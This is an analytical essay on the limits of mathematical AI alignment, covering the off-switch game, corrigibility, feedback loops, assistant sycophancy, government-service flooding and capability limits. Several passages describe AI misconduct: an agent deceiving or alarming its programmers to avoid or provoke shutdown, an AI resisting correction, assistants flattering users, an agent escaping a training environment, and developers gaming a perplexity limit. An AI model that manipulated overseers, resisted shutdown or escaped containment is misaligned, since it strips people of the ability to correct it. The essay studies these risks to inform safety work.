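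The game has one human, and only her benefit counts. Suppose an action is worth +10 to a company and −50 to the town downstream. A perfectly rational manager who cares only about the company will allow it, which is a success by the game's measure. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this as a separate source of misalignment from a badly stated objective or a lack of information about what the system is doing, since a system can do exactly what its owner wants, in full view, and still harm everyone else. LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, and that people should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Deciding between the company and the town requires governance, but stating objectives well and making systems easier to inspect are largely engineering,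 and LaCroix presents the framework as a complement to technical work.

Pressure on the person at the switch is easier to add to the mathematics. Suppose the manager loses a bonus whenever the machine stops. She approves every good action and approves bad ones with probability *f*. Waiting for her is worth 6 − 4*f*. If she approves everything, *f* is 1 and waiting is worth 2, the same as having no switch.

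| Who decides | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The robot alone | 2 |
| An overseer who never errs | 6 |
| An overseer who errs 20% of the time | 4 |
| An overseer who errs 40% of the time | 2 |
| An overseer who approves everything | 2 |

An inspector might find nothing wrong with the last arrangement, since the switch works, the robot doesn't interfere with it, and a human approves every action.

It is harder to express mathematically whether the overseer has any right to decide. If a thief with a stolen password had the same judgement as the manager, every figure in the table would stay the same. A modeller could give the thief a penalty, but would first have to know that the password was stolen and that this matters. People settle such procedural questions with contracts, laws and courts.

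### Corrigibility in five conditions

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that a corrigible AI must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any AI it builds must be corrigible too.

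To study this mathematically, they took the small case of a shutdown button and listed what an agent's utility function would have to do:

1. It makes the agent shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent this.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It lets the agent build other agents only if they also obey the button.
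5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal goal.

The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for its normal task and *c* points for shutting down on command, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By giving up 1 point from its task, the agent could falsely reassure them and cut that chance to 10%. Leaving them alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*, and deceiving them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so the agent does better by deceiving them if *c* is below 7.75. It could also give up 1 point to alarm them and raise the chance to 90%, which is better for it if *c* is above 10.25. The fewer points manipulation takes, the closer both limits are to 10. In this simple case, designers can set *c* to 10 and make the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but in 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no solution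 that met all five conditions.

Soares and colleagues doubted that making an AI uncertain about its goals would be enough to make it accept correction. An AI might be built to maximise people's inner satisfaction without being sure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by showing their dissatisfaction. But it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants please people more, and resist when the programmers try to stop it drugging everyone. It is unsure how to satisfy people, but it has no doubt that this is its goal, which is the part its programmers got wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot is trying to serve the human and has no other way to learn what she wants. They acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

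Even an agent that met all five conditions might be under the wrong person's control. Soares and colleagues define correction as whatever the AI's "creators regard as" corrective. Suppose a court orders a developer to install a safeguard, and the developer later decides that the safeguard is a bug. A corrigible AI would help remove it. The mathematics can be correct and still allow this, because it concerns whether people can correct a powerful machine at all. Showing that an AI is corrigible therefore doesn't show that it is under legitimate control.

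### What nobody can write down in advance

Lawyers have long dealt with instructions that don't cover everything. Even an order as specific as 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that rewards for AI are incomplete in the same way, and that misspecifying them is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

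They use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase placed in its path, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A worker whose contract doesn't mention vases will still walk round it, because she knows that her employer, her neighbours and perhaps a court would hold the damage against her. Adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't solve the general problem. If the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed, then unless the patients considered the vase sacred, nobody would care about it.

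Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI has to be able to predict what a community would condemn and weigh that against an action. Language models can now make many such predictions, as with the cleaning robot and the stray phone. But if the worker and her employer disagree about the vase, a court can hear them both and decide what their contract required. A model that predicts the court's decision doesn't give either of them a hearing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI will need its own legal institutions.

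In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly against fixed targets. Like Großmann, Spizzirri starts from the premise that values conflict, are hard to infer from behaviour and change over time, partly because of AI. Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to the process it governs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly describes preference training as optimisation against a static snapshot from the time of data collection.

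Spizzirri considers fixed specifications adequate for many limited tools that people monitor, and reserves the stronger warning for autonomous systems. Developers can also collect new data and revise their principles between models, which partly answers the complaint, but not for a model already in use. But an AI that kept revising its own standards might remove its willingness to accept correction, which is why Soares and colleagues require corrigibility to survive when an AI modifies itself. At least that willingness has to stay fixed for people to be able to keep changing the AI's other standards.

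### What the mathematics is good for

Many of these omissions were hard to see until somebody wrote the models down. Developers had been combining people's preferences by Borda count without knowing it, until a proof showed that they were. Siththaranjan and colleagues then used their analysis to design a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. On data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, it detected the conflict between the two. When they penalised answers with widely spread scores, the reward model favoured jailbroken answers much less often.

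Gölz and colleagues found that some methods handle disagreement better than others. One alternative to standard training looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat head to head, and its worst case is about as good as any method's can be. Under the usual constraint that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, standard training can do exponentially worse as β grows. This comparison takes average utility as the goal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would dispute, but it helps developers who share that goal decide which method to try.

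Mathematicians can also represent some of what critics say is missing, so a gap in one formal model may only mean that researchers need a better one. For example, incomplete preferences can describe options that are on a par, which utility functions can't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss proposals to use incomplete preferences to build agents that neither seek nor avoid shutdown. In the button example, an agent that didn't rank shutting down against carrying on might have no reason to give up 1 unit to change the odds.

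Computer scientists are not the only people who use abstraction. Kernahan, Doorn and colleagues observe that any organisation has to turn an aim such as fair hiring into particular arrangements, including algorithms, a legal basis and ways for applicants to seek redress. In their view, abstraction causes trouble when people leave something critical out of the problem. This criticism is more useful than a general objection to formulas, because a designer can look for what is missing.

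One way to keep track of what the mathematics leaves out is to state every guarantee with its conditions. The main theorem of the off-switch game, for example, is that the robot never gains by disabling the switch if the human is rational. Researchers working on "guaranteed safe AI" aim to prove that a real system meets a written safety specification as long as a given mathematical model of its surroundings is accurate.

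People outside the laboratory can investigate the conditions that a mathematical safety guarantee depends on. If the guarantee requires the overseer to err less than 40% of the time, a regulator can ask how the company measured her error rate, and whether she loses money when she presses the off switch. A regulator told only that "the system has an off switch" would not be prompted to ask either question. But some conditions are so demanding that the guarantee applies to almost no real case, which might be true of a theorem that assumes perfectly rational humans. A proof also doesn't establish that its specification is the right one. A proof that a prison's doors open only on the warden's order would hold even if the prisoners had never had a trial.

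## What if deployment changes the people and institutions a model serves?

A reward model captures what raters preferred when a developer collected their judgements. The assistant's answers may later change what its users prefer, what they can do without help and how they deal with a court or a council. Ignoring such changes is the ripple effect trap. Selbst and colleagues mostly had to reason about what might happen with pretrial risk scores. Researchers studying AI assistants now have some mathematics and some data, although the mathematics depends on a number that nobody seems to have measured.

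### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, and the higher payments then make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcome they predict. Machine learning normally assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. In the paper's framework, a model with parameters θ produces its own distribution, D(θ), so a different model would have led to different data.

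Developers usually handle changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data and fit the next model to it. A model is performatively stable if this process returns the same model.

Suppose we rate an assistant's agreeableness from 0 (it never agrees just to please) to 1 (it always does). Users' taste for agreement is 0.2 plus half of the current assistant's agreeableness, and the developer makes each new assistant exactly as agreeable as users want. If the first assistant is at 0, the next four are at 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375. The distance to 0.4 halves each time, and the loop settles there because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so users end up wanting twice as much agreement as they did at the start.

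If the response is *s* instead of one half, and *s* is between 0 and 1, the loop settles at 0.2/(1 − *s*).

| Response *s* | First four retrained assistants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | Stays at 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.38 | Settles at 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 | Settles at 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.73, 1.07 | Runs off the scale |

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They use ε for the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss, which measures the model's errors, must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β, and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere and so has a single minimum. Retraining then converges to one stable model if ε < γ/β. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if ε is less than 1. This is why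 the loop in the table diverges once the response is stronger than one to one. They also show that retraining may never settle if any of these conditions fails.

A stable model can still have changed its users for the worse. A developer who surveyed people at the end of the example would find a taste of 0.4 and an assistant that matched it perfectly, but couldn't tell from the survey that the taste used to be 0.2.

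Aiming for the lowest possible error can be worse still. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that rate by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on a forecast of 62.5%, which matches the coin's actual rate of heads. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is about 66.7%, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If the forecast were about a person, the forecaster would likewise reduce the error by making that person more predictable.

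The original theorem doesn't cover large neural networks because their losses aren't strongly convex. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that without the theorem's conditions, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. It also proves that methods with low regret, which do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice, reach a form of stability however people respond. A review of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes a similar result for generative models that learn partly from their own output, where retraining settles as long as the generated share of the data is small enough. To apply these theorems to flattery, a developer would still need to know *s* for real users.

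### Where police look and what users like

Police forces have decided where to patrol using software that predicts where crime will occur. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol records five crimes a week wherever it goes. District A starts with 51 recorded crimes and district B with 50. If the police always patrol the district with more recorded crime, after 20 weeks A has 151 and B still has 50. Every entry is accurate, but A now appears to have about three times as much crime as B.

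*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model that explains why such loops run away. (Two of the researchers, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, later helped name the abstraction traps.) In the model, crimes that residents report weaken the loop but can't eliminate it. Changing the software's input data can eliminate it without changing the algorithm, and the software then learns the true crime rate. The remedy was technical, but researchers could find it only by including the patrols in their analysis.

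Ensign and colleagues had a true crime rate to aim for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder case, where the AI can change the standard that people use to judge it. The usual mathematics of decision-making gives an event one reward. Carroll and colleagues allow a person's reward function to change, partly because of what the AI does, so the same person may score the same event differently later.

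Suppose an app can show a user one of two things, and she currently rates the first at 5 and the second at 1. After a month of the second, she would rate it at 8 and still rate the first at 5. The designer would choose the first option based on her present ratings and the second based on her later ones. Neither option qualifies if it has to win by both. The ratings could be the same whether the second option is piano lessons or conspiracy videos.

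Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural definitions of alignment for such cases and find that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing alignment techniques can reward an AI for questionable influence. The relevant difference between the piano lessons and the videos is probably that the user asked to learn the piano and knew it would change her, but her ratings don't record that.

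Großmann calls this problem "performative target shift" and suggests that people who often deal with AI may become more willing to let it act on its own. This is plausible, but he presents it as a possibility, not a measured effect.

### What happens to users?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of how real conversations with an AI assistant might disempower people. The researchers, from Anthropic and academia, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

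Researchers can rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. For example, the assistant might confirm a delusion, or a user might let it decide whether a partner is a bad person. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe", so the researchers could analyse the conversations without reading them.

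| What the study looked for | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations on relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
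| The same, in software development | under 1% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of the worst, the assistant agreed with users that they were under surveillance or were prophets. Agreeing with users' existing beliefs was a more common problem than inventing facts. In other conversations, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

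Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That is reasonable, but rating errors could also make the figures too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, because both "mild" and "severe" are within one level of "moderate".

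Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. These findings are evidence for one half of the loop in the table, in which users' approval can push a model towards flattery.

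There is much less evidence that flattery increases the taste for flattery. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person's taste over time. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. But this may be because different people began to send feedback, or because users came to trust the assistant more.

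Users can also push back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread reports that it flattered people too much. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate the pressure towards flattery. The episode also shows that people can notice a feedback loop and interrupt it.

Several experiments have measured shorter-term effects. People who researched political topics with a language model looked for confirmation of their views more than people who used ordinary search, even when the sources were balanced. In a study of 900 people, GPT-4 used personal details to tailor its arguments, which raised the odds of agreement by over 80%. That increase would take agreement from 50% to about 64%. Models were also less accurate with users who indicated that they believed misinformation. These results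 show that chatbots can change opinions and that they adapt to the opinions users already have, but not how long either effect lasts or how it affects a whole society.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conjecture that people who rely on the same few models may come to think alike, or that personalised assistants may instead harden everyone's existing views. They admit that it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

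The first conjecture matters because groups often do better than their members when the members make different mistakes. Suppose eleven people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently. Their majority is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven instead repeat the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, each person's accuracy rises to 80%, but the group's falls to 80%. Testing either the model or the individuals would show only the improvement. A model that was right more than 92% of the time would remove the problem for this question, but not for questions about values, which may have no correct answer.

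### Skill without the assistant

A doctor who reads scans with AI may become worse at reading them alone. To find out, researchers would have to test doctors without the AI before and after a period of using it, and preferably compare them with doctors who never used it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite lower effort during assisted work as a known effect of language models, but this is different from lost skill.

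Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the skill was essential to seeing the world accurately, judging it by one's own values or acting on those values. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered.

If using an AI leaves a doctor out of practice, the harm depends largely on whether the hospital relies on her to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI misses 10% of tumours and the doctor catches half of those, so together they miss 5%. If she later catches only a fifth, they miss 8%. An audit of the AI alone would show a 10% miss rate both times. The hospital might still be better off with the AI if she used to miss 15% on her own, but it would be wrong to keep assuming a 5% miss rate.

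### Offices that relied on effort

Writing an appeal or a request for public records takes time, which limits how many a public office receives. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that offices came to depend on this limit. In their first example, which doesn't involve AI, activists sent local election offices so many records requests after the 2020 American election that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. AI lets one person produce that many requests with almost no effort, and every one of them can be polite and within the rules.

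Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals about requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026 and now takes them only through its website or by post. According to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), officials were worried about long AI-written submissions with errors and irrelevant material. One wrote that some were so long "you are at risk of missing something or misinterpreting it".

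The case is better evidence of how an office reacts to the prospect of many automated appeals than of their arrival. Another official wrote that the office had not yet seen many such appeals but would. A spokesperson told TheStory.ie that there was no evidence of a risk from automated appeals, though people were using AI in submissions much more. An appeal costs €50, which would make a mass campaign expensive. Officials recognised that the new rule could shut people out, and one suggested keeping other ways to apply because of the office's duties under equality law.

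British public bodies seem to struggle more with the length of submissions than with their number. A group of local government lawyers told *The Guardian* that most complaints were now ten times as long as before, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of its report. The longest known complaint ran to about 200 pages. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak.

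The most systematic evidence comes from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They considered 2,288 services in 12 countries and found 84 cases in which AI could plausibly make submissions easier, demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source attributed the change to AI. Some German social courts, for instance, attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the 84 cases and more numerous in 60%.

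Schmitz and colleagues say their method can't show that AI caused the increases, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. The strain so far has been moderate, far less severe than the gradual disempowerment some researchers fear, in which people lose influence over their institutions altogether. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most floods.

Governments' response to the flood of submissions may do more damage than the flood itself, however. Fees, limits on submissions and compulsory appointments are quick to introduce, and governments had already added such measures in 14 of the 84 cases. These discourage poor people and those who struggle with technology more than they discourage others. They may therefore exclude some of the people AI has just helped, such as someone who was always entitled to a benefit but couldn't manage the form. Governments can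 instead redesign the service, which often takes years, or use AI to sort submissions, which they had begun to do in some form in 21 cases. But sorting errors then affect who gets a hearing.

### What could a developer change?

Some of this is an ordinary fault in the model. A developer can count how often an assistant invents a legal case, cites the law of the wrong country or turns a one-page complaint into twenty pages, and can train it to stop. Developers can do the same when an assistant confirms users' delusions, since Sharma and colleagues have shown one way to estimate how often this happens. They could also stop treating a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation as proof that it was good for the user, and perhaps ask the user again a month later.

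A developer could measure the missing number in the loop by giving two random groups of users assistants that differed in agreeableness by 0.4, then asking both groups some months later how much agreement they wanted. If their answers differed by 0.2, the response would be one half. The developer still wouldn't know how much influence is acceptable, a question that Carroll and colleagues found hard to answer with a formula. A less flattering assistant might also lose users to a more flattering rival, and one company can't prevent that by retraining its own model.

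Training a model better can't remove the limit on how many cases a public office can handle. Suppose an office has 400 staff hours a week and receives 100 appeals that take four hours each. If AI makes the appeals so long that they take eight hours, the office falls behind by 50 appeals a week. A developer can fix this by making the assistant write briefly and accurately. But if brief, accurate help leads 200 people with good grounds to appeal each week, the office falls behind by 100 appeals a week.

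The developer could make the assistant refuse to write appeals, but nearly everyone who asks has an honest reason, so refusing would do far more harm than good. It would also bring back the old filter, which let through people with time and education whether or not they had the better case. The office needs more staff, or a procedure that takes two hours instead of four.

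## Is technical alignment the right kind of answer to AI risk?

If a public office has a backlog of well-founded appeals and a developer responds by improving the writing assistant, the developer has fallen into the solutionism trap. Critics make the same complaint about alignment as a response to AI risk in general.

In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the word "solutionism" for the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. One of his examples is BinCam, a rubbish bin that photographed what people threw away and posted the pictures on Facebook to encourage recycling.

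Two years earlier, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Eric Baumer and Six Silberman had asked when designers should build nothing. They suggested checking whether a low-tech approach would work as well, whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses, and whether it solves only a version of the problem that a computer can handle. Reward models are open to the last objection because they replace what people want with a score.

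Choosing to build nothing has a different effect in alignment, though. A court that rejects a risk score can go without one, but if alignment researchers stopped work, other people would still be building AI. Alignment is more like a repair than a new product, so a critic has to show that alignment work makes things worse, that the effort would do more good elsewhere, or that people should stop building AI.

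### What "solve alignment, then proceed" assumes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares and Fallenstein worked on corrigibility, called in 2026 for AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann quotes this statement and objects that it treats alignment as something researchers can solve once and for all, even though the target and the surroundings keep changing.

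The plan also depends on three conditions that a proof of alignment wouldn't establish. Everyone who builds powerful AI has to use the solution, including people who would rather not spend the money or effort. The people the AI obeys must have acceptable aims. And society has to cope with whatever obedient AI makes possible.

In *ASI Existential Risk* (2025), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen thinks the power ASI confers, whether people or machines end up using it, is a more fundamental danger than the loss of human control that many people worry about.

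His argument starts from the fact that deep knowledge can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern electronics and medicine, and also nuclear weapons. There may be an undiscovered "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but a superintelligence that sped up science might find one centuries before people would, or one they would never have found.

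Some people would use AI to try to cause a catastrophe, and Nielsen worries that it would supply the competence such groups have mostly lacked. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens.

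An aligned model would refuse to help someone cause harm, but that protects people only if nobody can get an unaligned one. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to give far more help to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Militaries and some open-source groups may also want unrestricted models. Nielsen thinks these will always be easier to build than restricted ones, because "understand reality" is a clear goal, while people keep arguing about what a model should refuse.

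### Can success at alignment make things worse?

Nielsen also argues that alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because it makes AI easier to sell. This argument has some merit, since the training with human feedback that made language models better behaved also made them into products.

Suppose alignment work halves the chance that any one deployment ends in disaster, but makes AI so useful that companies deploy three times as much of it. The expected number of disasters then rises by half. Alignment work lowers that number only if deployment less than doubles as a result. Nielsen doesn't estimate how much alignment work increases deployment. It would be hard to do so, because companies had plenty of other reasons to build AI, and the estimate should include only the deployment that alignment work caused.

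When another user reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong, readers raised further objections. One suggested aligning AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader pointed out that people have often foreseen such dangers early, and thought a superintelligence should be able to do so too. Alignment would also directly address another danger the reader raised, which requires no recipe for ruin. The reader thought an AI that ran enough robots and infrastructure could drive humanity extinct if it one day stopped providing for people's basic needs.

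Nielsen's example of mirror bacteria supports both sides. These would be copies of ordinary bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and immune systems might not recognise them. Scientists who had been working towards mirror life saw the danger, published a warning and publicly gave up the work. So people can foresee a catastrophe, as the reader said, and they can respond without a technical fix, as Nielsen would like. But this depended on a small group of experts who could all be persuaded, and cheap superintelligence would greatly increase the number of people who would need persuading.

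In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider a future AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. Such an AI may take over if its goals differ from ours, but if it does what its operators want, one or more of them may take over. Other philosophers had treated this as a dilemma that follows from the meaning of "aligned".

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that an AI is always aligned with some group, and that the people at risk of misuse are those outside it. If the group included everyone whose interests count morally, nobody would be at risk of misuse. Whether alignment increases misuse therefore depends on which techniques people use and who controls them.

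They are fairly pessimistic on that question. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to someone with bad aims, and training it to be harmless only partly offsets this because people can often undo that training. Corrigibility has a similar problem, since whoever can correct an AI can also redirect it. An AI that started with its owners' goals but didn't update when those goals changed would be harder to misuse over a long period, but it would also drift out of alignment. They are more hopeful about robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it.

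Suppose, using invented numbers, that a powerful AI has a 20% chance of taking over and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse. The misuse risk is low because nobody can steer the AI well. Alignment work cuts the takeover risk to 5% but raises the misuse risk to 10%.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Either catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the alignment work | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| With it | 5% | 10% | 15% |
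| With it, if misuse rises more | 5% | 20% | 25% |

(The totals assume that only one of the two can happen.) In the second row, the work is still worth doing, but it reduces the total risk by 7 points rather than 15. In the third row, it does harm. The tradeoff is a reason to estimate both columns. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their own conclusion about current techniques speculative.

They find that social measures have this problem less often. Slowing a race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, making developers liable for harm and checking customers' identities should all reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. Publishing a model's weights is an exception, because it helps both independent safety researchers and malicious users.

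### Stopping, adapting or using something simpler

For some uses, the remedy is to choose a different tool. Dobbe, who argues for simpler software in safety-critical work, would have a hospital choose a program its engineers can analyse. This is probably the easiest non-technical option to adopt, because the hospital can decide alone. But it does little about general-purpose AI elsewhere, which could still attack the hospital's network.

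Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects MIRI's proposal for a halt that would apply to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose the benefits. He does want to slow down, and proposes legislation that would include audits, outside evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei has an obvious interest in whether development is halted. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

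Großmann puts more weight on social resilience. He wants developers and institutions to watch for harm after deployment and respond together, for instance when agents start to overwhelm a public office. He also wants whoever deploys an agent or gives it resources to remain identifiable and accountable for what it does. These measures don't require anyone to predict which harm will come first, but they work much less well against a catastrophe that leaves no time to respond.

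### A limit on capability, and how to measure it

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of restraint. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

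The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since a limit that can be raised is still a limit, but the proposal would have to specify the limit and who has authority over it.

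OpenAI suggests basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Suppose a model gave the next three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which here is about 1.39. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid developers to train a model whose perplexity falls below some value.

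Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own losses, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, including that it misses what a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning. The figures come from Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and from a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

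| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point with the example of a model that is extremely capable but never uses the letter Z. Suppose one word in 200 contains a Z, and a developer trains a model to give each such word a probability of about two in a billion instead of the usual 14% or so. The loss rises by about 0.09, which raises a perplexity of 4 to about 4.4. The model looks nearly 10% worse by that measure but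 can do almost everything it could before. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development.

Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

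All of these need technical tests, as does OpenAI's first threshold, which should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. An agreement to limit AI is a political act, but the parties can't write its terms or check compliance without the kind of research that critics call solutionist. The parties also face the formalism trap, since OpenAI describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", and they could easily forget that it is only an approximation.

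### The limits of restraint and policy

Developers have already paused or delayed work voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a restricted training environment, even though the pause significantly set it back against competitors. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

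How long a pause by the leading developer delays AI progress depends on how close its rivals are. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, a rival that keeps going catches up in three months. The pause then delays further progress by three months at most, and the rival may be less careful. Pausing may still be worthwhile if the leader learns something that others can use, or if others also pause.

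A collective halt avoids this problem but needs a rule for when to end. If "solved" means a guarantee for every possible situation, and Großmann is right that nobody can give one, MIRI's halt would be permanent. If it means a low enough failure rate, somebody has to make the partly political choice of a rate and then do the technical work of testing for it. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

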